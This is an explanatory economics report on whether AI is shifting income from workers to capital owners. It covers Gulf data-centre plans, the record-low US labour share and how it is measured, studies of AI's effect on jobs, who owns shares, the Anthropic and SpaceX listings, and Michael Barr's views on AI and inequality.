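Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Qatar have cheap energy and large investment funds, and they want data centres to replace some of their income from oil and gas. They depend on the United States for chips and mostly on American laboratories for frontier models.

The database behind Epoch AI's study of AI supercomputers lists a planned 1.5-gigawatt campus at Neom, in Saudi Arabia, under a $5 billion agreement with the developer DataVolt. The first 300 megawatts should open in 2028. At Epoch's American prices, buildings for 300 megawatts of computing equipment cost about $3.6 billion and the servers and networking another $7.8 billion, so the agreement would cover little more than the first phase's buildings. Abu Dhabi plans a 5-gigawatt campus, but in November 2025 the American government allowed the Emirati company G42 to buy the equivalent of only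 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, which would draw less than 150 megawatts. The American government can therefore limit how much of the campus the Emirates fill, however cheap their gas is.

After war broke out in Iran, Epoch AI wrote in April 2026 that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz probably wouldn't derail the global data-centre build-out but could disrupt Gulf investment in AI. A data centre can't be moved to a safer country, and lenders will want a higher return on one they think they might lose.

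The Gulf states' funds can buy shares in AI companies elsewhere, an option that a country with electricity but no capital to invest lacks. Abu Dhabi's MGX has invested in OpenAI and xAI, and Qatar's sovereign fund has invested in Anthropic. These holdings can make money even if the Gulf states build no new data centres at home.

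## Has income shifted from workers to owners, and who owns the capital?

A sovereign fund can buy shares in AI companies, but most households live on their pay. In the United States, workers' share of income is the lowest since records began in 1947. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) put it at 52.8% for the second quarter of 2026. According to EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026), Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, said in November that the share had stayed between 60% and 65% from the end of the Second World War until it began to fall in 2001.

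The 52.8% figure for the second quarter is still widely quoted but out of date. In November the Bureau of Labor Statistics revised its data back to 2021 and reported 53.0% for the third quarter, which it called the lowest on record. The revised second-quarter figure must therefore be above 53.0%, and the revised cost and price indexes imply about 53.4%.

### What the labour share measures

The official labour share covers nonfarm businesses, which produce about 76% of gross domestic product. It is the cost of employing people, including benefits and employers' payroll taxes, divided by the value of what those businesses produce. That output is worth roughly $24 trillion a year, so one percentage point of the share is about $240 billion a year.

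Self-employed people complicate the calculation because their income pays for both their work and their equipment. The Bureau assumes that they earn the same per hour as employees in the same sector. If a self-employed plumber works 2,000 hours and employees earn $40 an hour, $80,000 counts as labour income and anything above that as capital income. In *The Decline of the U.S. Labor Share* (2013), the economists Michael Elsby, Bart Hobijn and Ayşegül Şahin attributed about a third of the fall in labour's share up to then to how statisticians estimate this income. Barr also said that classification changes explain part of the fall, but that a downward trend remains after adjusting for them.

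The figure also does not subtract depreciation. Suppose businesses produce $100, pay workers $53 and spend $17 replacing worn-out equipment. Workers receive 53% of the total but 64% of the $83 left after replacing equipment. Depreciation matters for AI because chips wear out quickly. In the earlier example of a 1-gigawatt data centre, about 70% of what the data centre must earn each year goes to repaying its purchase price. A data-centre boom can therefore lower the official labour share by more than it raises owners' share of income after depreciation.

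Other countries have seen a smaller fall. The International Labour Organization's *World Employment and Social Outlook* (2024) estimated that the world's labour share fell from 53.9% in 2004 to 52.3% in 2024, though its figures cover whole economies, so the levels aren't comparable with the American ones. *Revisiting the Global Decline of the (Non-Housing) Labor Share* (2020), by Germán Gutiérrez and Sophie Piton, compared rich countries after excluding housing and treating the self-employed consistently. It found that the share had fallen in the United States but had been broadly stable in Europe. European companies use much the same technology, so technology alone probably didn't cause the American fall.

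### How much of the fall came before AI

The 1960 figure below comes from *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026). The Bureau published the last figure, and the rest can be calculated from its indexes, because the labour share equals labour cost per unit of output divided by the price of that unit.

| Period | American labour share |
|---|---|
| Late 1960 | 66.2% |
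| 2017 | 56.5% |
| 2024 | 54.6% |
| 2025 | 54.2% |
| First quarter 2026 | 54.1% |
| Second quarter 2026 | 53.4% |
| Third quarter 2026 | 53.0% |

Even measured from 60%, the bottom of the old range, the share had fallen 5.4 points by 2024 and has fallen only 1.6 points since. At least three-quarters of the decline therefore came before most companies used AI much. Phillips also cites the JPMorgan economist Michael Feroli, who found that the return on capital moved to a higher level around the time of the pandemic.

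Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, says that recent productivity gains mostly predate the AI boom too, and attributes them to a decade of ordinary automation, cost-cutting and investment (Roytburg, 2026, *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low*). But Indeed Hiring Lab (2026), the research arm of a jobs website, lists early effects of AI among several possible explanations.

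Oil probably contributed to the sharp drop in the labour share in the second quarter of 2026. Businesses' prices rose at an annual rate of 7.0%, while their labour costs per unit of output rose at 1.9%. Daco attributes that period's inflation to oil, and higher oil prices raise producers' profits without any extra work. But the labour share fell again in the third quarter, when prices rose much more slowly, so oil can't be the whole explanation.

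Workers' pay has risen even though their share of income has fallen. In the year to the third quarter, hourly pay rose by 1.0% after adjusting for consumer prices, while output per hour rose by 2.1%.

### Evidence on replaced workers

AI could lower the labour share by doing work that companies used to pay people for. But Axios' *Fed governor Barr* (2026) describes a survey of 6,000 managers in four countries, in which more than 90% said AI had not affected employment at their companies. A similar proportion saw no change in labour productivity.

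Pay records from Denmark are consistent with this. For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Markets* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 occupations that AI chatbots might affect, and linked their answers to official data on pay and hours. They found that adopting chatbots had no measurable effect on workers' earnings or hours, and could rule out an average effect of more than 1%. However, the data end in 2024, before companies had capable AI agents.

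Young Americans may already be losing work to AI. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, used payroll records covering millions of workers to compare jobs with more and less exposure to AI within the same companies, so that a company's general troubles would not distort the result. It found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 13% relative to the less exposed ones since late 2022. This is serious for those workers but has little effect on the national labour share. If they earned 1% of all pay and lost 13% of it, the labour share would fall by only 0.07 percentage points.

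These studies examine jobs and pay, while *AI innovation and the labor share in European regions* (2025), by Antonio Minniti, Klaus Prettner and Francesco Venturini, estimates the effect on the labour share itself. Using data from 2000 onwards, they found that each doubling of a region's AI innovation, measured by patents, lowered its labour share by 0.5–1.6%, or 0.3–0.8 percentage points for a region with a share of 52%. Most of the data are older than ChatGPT, and patents show where companies develop AI, which may not be where they use it.

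### Profit margins and capital-heavy industries

AI can also lower the labour share without replacing anyone, if companies with few competitors charge more. Profit per unit of output at American companies outside finance rose by 17.8% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' first estimate. Roytburg puts profit margins at a record 14.9% of gross domestic product. Neither figure separates the effect of AI from other causes, such as oil.

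Nvidia's accounts give an idea of how much AI has lowered the labour share. The company's latest annualised operating profit is $310 billion, up from $81 billion in its financial year to January 2025. If all of the extra $229 billion counts towards American output, this increase has lowered the labour share by about half a percentage point (53% × 229 ÷ 24,000).

The labour share also falls when capital-heavy industries grow faster than others. Suppose restaurants pay 70% of their income to workers and data centres pay 2%. If data centres grow from 1% to 3% of the economy and restaurants' share shrinks by the same two points, the national labour share falls by about 1.4 points, even though no business has changed how it divides its income. The AI data centres in Epoch AI's database would need to earn $133 billion a year, or 0.55% of American business output. Because they have almost no payroll,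 they would lower the labour share by about 0.3 points.

Nvidia and the data centres could therefore account for up to half of the 1.6-point fall since 2024. This estimate is generous because some of the data centres are abroad or were already running in 2024, and national accounts may attribute part of Nvidia's profit to other countries. But it leaves out the profits of other AI companies. Still, on these figures, AI has probably lowered the labour share more through profits and investment than through lost jobs.

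Much of the equipment is imported, so the pay and profits from making it don't enter American income figures. Roytburg reports that net imports of large computers, mainly AI servers, reached an annual rate of $450 billion in the summer of 2026, compared with about $50 billion a year until 2023. Imported servers affect the American labour share mainly once they start earning money for their owners.

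### Who owns the shares

Workers would lose less from a falling labour share if they owned a large share of the capital. According to EconoTimes's report on the Federal Reserve's 2025 Survey of Consumer Finances, published in October 2026, the wealthiest tenth of American households held nearly three-quarters of all wealth. The top 1% held about a third, and the bottom half held about 2%. The median household had $215,000 in wealth, while a household needed $16.3 million to be in the top 1%.

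Publicly traded shares are even more concentrated than wealth as a whole. The 40% of households between the middle and the top tenth held 17% of them by value. The bottom half can't own much, so the top tenth must hold roughly 80%. The average household in the top tenth therefore receives about 19 times as much in dividends as the average household in the next 40%.

Many people own shares only through a pension. Steven Rosenthal and Theo Burke estimated in *Who's Left to Tax?* (2020) that retirement plans and accounts held about 30% of the shares in American companies, and foreign investors about 40%. Whether workers gain from a rise in AI shares depends on the type of plan. The rise increases the value of an individual retirement account, but a worker who has been promised a fixed pension usually receives the same amount. The employer benefits instead, because it has to contribute less.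 For public employees' pensions, the benefit ultimately goes to taxpayers.

Counting promised pensions makes wealth look somewhat less concentrated. Barr (2026), in *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards*, put the top tenth's share of wealth at 59%. That figure comes from a different set of Federal Reserve accounts, which differ from the survey partly because they include these pensions.

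### What the SpaceX and Anthropic listings changed

Until 2026, few Americans could buy shares in SpaceX or Anthropic directly. Private companies sell shares mainly to investors who have more than $1 million, not counting their home, or earn more than $200,000 a year. Now that both companies have listed their shares, anyone with a brokerage account can buy them, as can ordinary pension and index funds. Small investors can become part-owners of data centres by buying SpaceX shares, but less so by buying Anthropic's, because Anthropic mostly leases the data centres it uses.

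But small investors bought in after much of the growth in Anthropic's value. Investors valued the company at $61.5 billion in March 2025 and at about $1.5 trillion when it listed in November 2026, roughly 24 times as much. Early investors' gain per share was smaller than that, because the company issued new shares in between. Some small investors had already benefited indirectly, since Amazon and Google own part of Anthropic and most broad American index funds hold both.

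Anthropic's offering was also small relative to the company, raising $81 billion, or about 5% of the valuation. If American households had bought all of it in the same proportions as they own other listed shares, the 40% of households between the middle and the top tenth would own about $14 billion of it, or around $260 each. Families with no savings can't buy shares even when a company is listed.

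### Why AI might narrow wages but widen wealth

AI could reduce wage inequality while increasing wealth inequality. *AI Adoption and Inequality* (Rockall, Tavares and Pizzinelli, 2025), an International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper, models this for Britain, using a survey of 28,588 workers to identify who has a job exposed to AI and who owns which assets. About 60% of workers at the 90th percentile of income have jobs in which AI could do a large share of the tasks, compared with 15% at the 10th percentile.

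In the model, AI takes over some of the high earners' tasks and lowers their pay, while higher productivity raises the pay of low earners. But high earners also own the most capital and hold more of it in company shares. When capital takes over more tasks and savers can't quickly supply more of it, the return on capital rises.

Suppose a lawyer earns £100,000 and owns £1 million of shares, while a cleaner earns £20,000 and owns none. The lawyer's pay then falls by 5%, the cleaner's pay rises by 2%, and the return on shares rises by one percentage point. The lawyer loses £5,000 in pay but gains £10,000 from shares, while the cleaner gains £400. The gap between their wages narrows by £5,400, but the gap between their total incomes widens by £4,600, and the lawyer can invest the extra income.

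The table shows the model's results in Gini points, on a scale from 0 to 100. The second row covers earlier automation, which mostly replaced routine work.

| Technology | Wage inequality | Wealth inequality |
|---|---|---|
| AI | −1.73 | +7.18 |
| Earlier automation | +2.05 | +6.89 |

The forecast for wages is much less certain than the one for wealth. When Rockall and colleagues let AI make high earners more productive as well as replace some of their tasks, wage inequality fell by less, or not at all, but wealth inequality still rose markedly. The model also assumes that AI affects as much work as earlier automation did, so the size of the results could be far off. The sample leaves out the self-employed and entrepreneurs, who own many of the businesses that might gain.

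In another version, companies choose how much AI to adopt, and a 15% tax on capital lowers the Gini coefficient for wealth by 3.7 points but reduces output by 26.9%. That loss is very large for a modest tax, and its size depends on how much companies would cut back on AI in response.

### Barr's two cases

In February, Barr (2026) described several possible futures in *What will artificial intelligence mean for the labor market and the economy?* In one, which he called a "jobless boom", the economy does well but workers do badly, according to Fortune (2026). In another, AI capabilities stall.

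In his July speech, Barr argued that AI could widen inequality. It could replace young graduates as well as less skilled workers, and those who use it most might gain the most. In a Federal Reserve survey, 43% of workers with a graduate degree had used AI in the previous month, compared with 10% of those with no more than a high-school education. Barr shared Vipra and Korinek's worry that a few companies might dominate, and added that leading companies can use their own models to build better ones. If a few companies did dominate, returns would go mainly to their owners.

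In the same speech, Barr said AI could reduce inequality by giving people skills that once took years to acquire. In an experiment by Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang, college-educated professionals wrote short reports and analyses, some of them using an AI chatbot. The chatbot cut the average time by 40% and improved quality by 18%, and the people who had done worst without it improved the most. Barr added that new technology often creates jobs nobody had foreseen, and that AI could help people start businesses without first learning accounting or programming.

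However, the experiment measured people's work, not their pay. If AI lets most people write a good report, employers may stop paying extra for good writers. Customers gain from this if companies compete; otherwise owners do. Barr therefore emphasised competition, though he said it would not be enough by itself. Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026) reports that in November he contrasted a future in which AI becomes "a cheap and ubiquitous commodity" with one in which income flows to the owners of a few successful companies. So far, the rapid fall in the price of a given level of AI capability favours the first outcome. IANS (2026), an Indian news agency, reports that Barr also thought competition had kept access relatively broad.

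### Data that would show an effect of AI

A single quarter's labour share is weak evidence because the figure can be revised. The November revisions raised the first-quarter figure for 2026 from 53.7% to about 54.1% and the second-quarter figure by more than half a percentage point. The Bureau will revise the third-quarter figure on 8 December.

Data for separate industries would be more informative, because each way in which AI might lower the labour share should leave a different pattern.

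| Cause | Labour share within industries | Hours worked |
|---|---|---|
| AI replaces workers | Falls most where companies use AI heavily | Fall relative to output in those industries |
| AI raises profit margins | Falls among suppliers with few competitors, such as chip designers | Little change relative to output |
| Capital-heavy industries grow | Little change | Grow more slowly than output in the whole economy |

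Economists could compare industries that use AI heavily with those that hardly use it, before and after 2023. If the labour share fell much further in the first group, and the same happened in Europe, AI would be a likely cause. A fall only in the United States would point towards weaker competition, workers' weaker bargaining power or other national causes. Economists should also measure the labour share with depreciation subtracted from total income. If the share fell without this adjustment but not with it, the extra capital income would mostly be paying for replacement chips.

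Share-based pay could hide a shift of income from workers to owners for a while. American statistics generally count this pay as labour income when staff receive the shares or exercise their options. If employees of AI companies received an extra $100 billion in such pay in a year, the official labour share would rise by about 0.4 percentage points, even though nearly all the money would go to a few thousand people.
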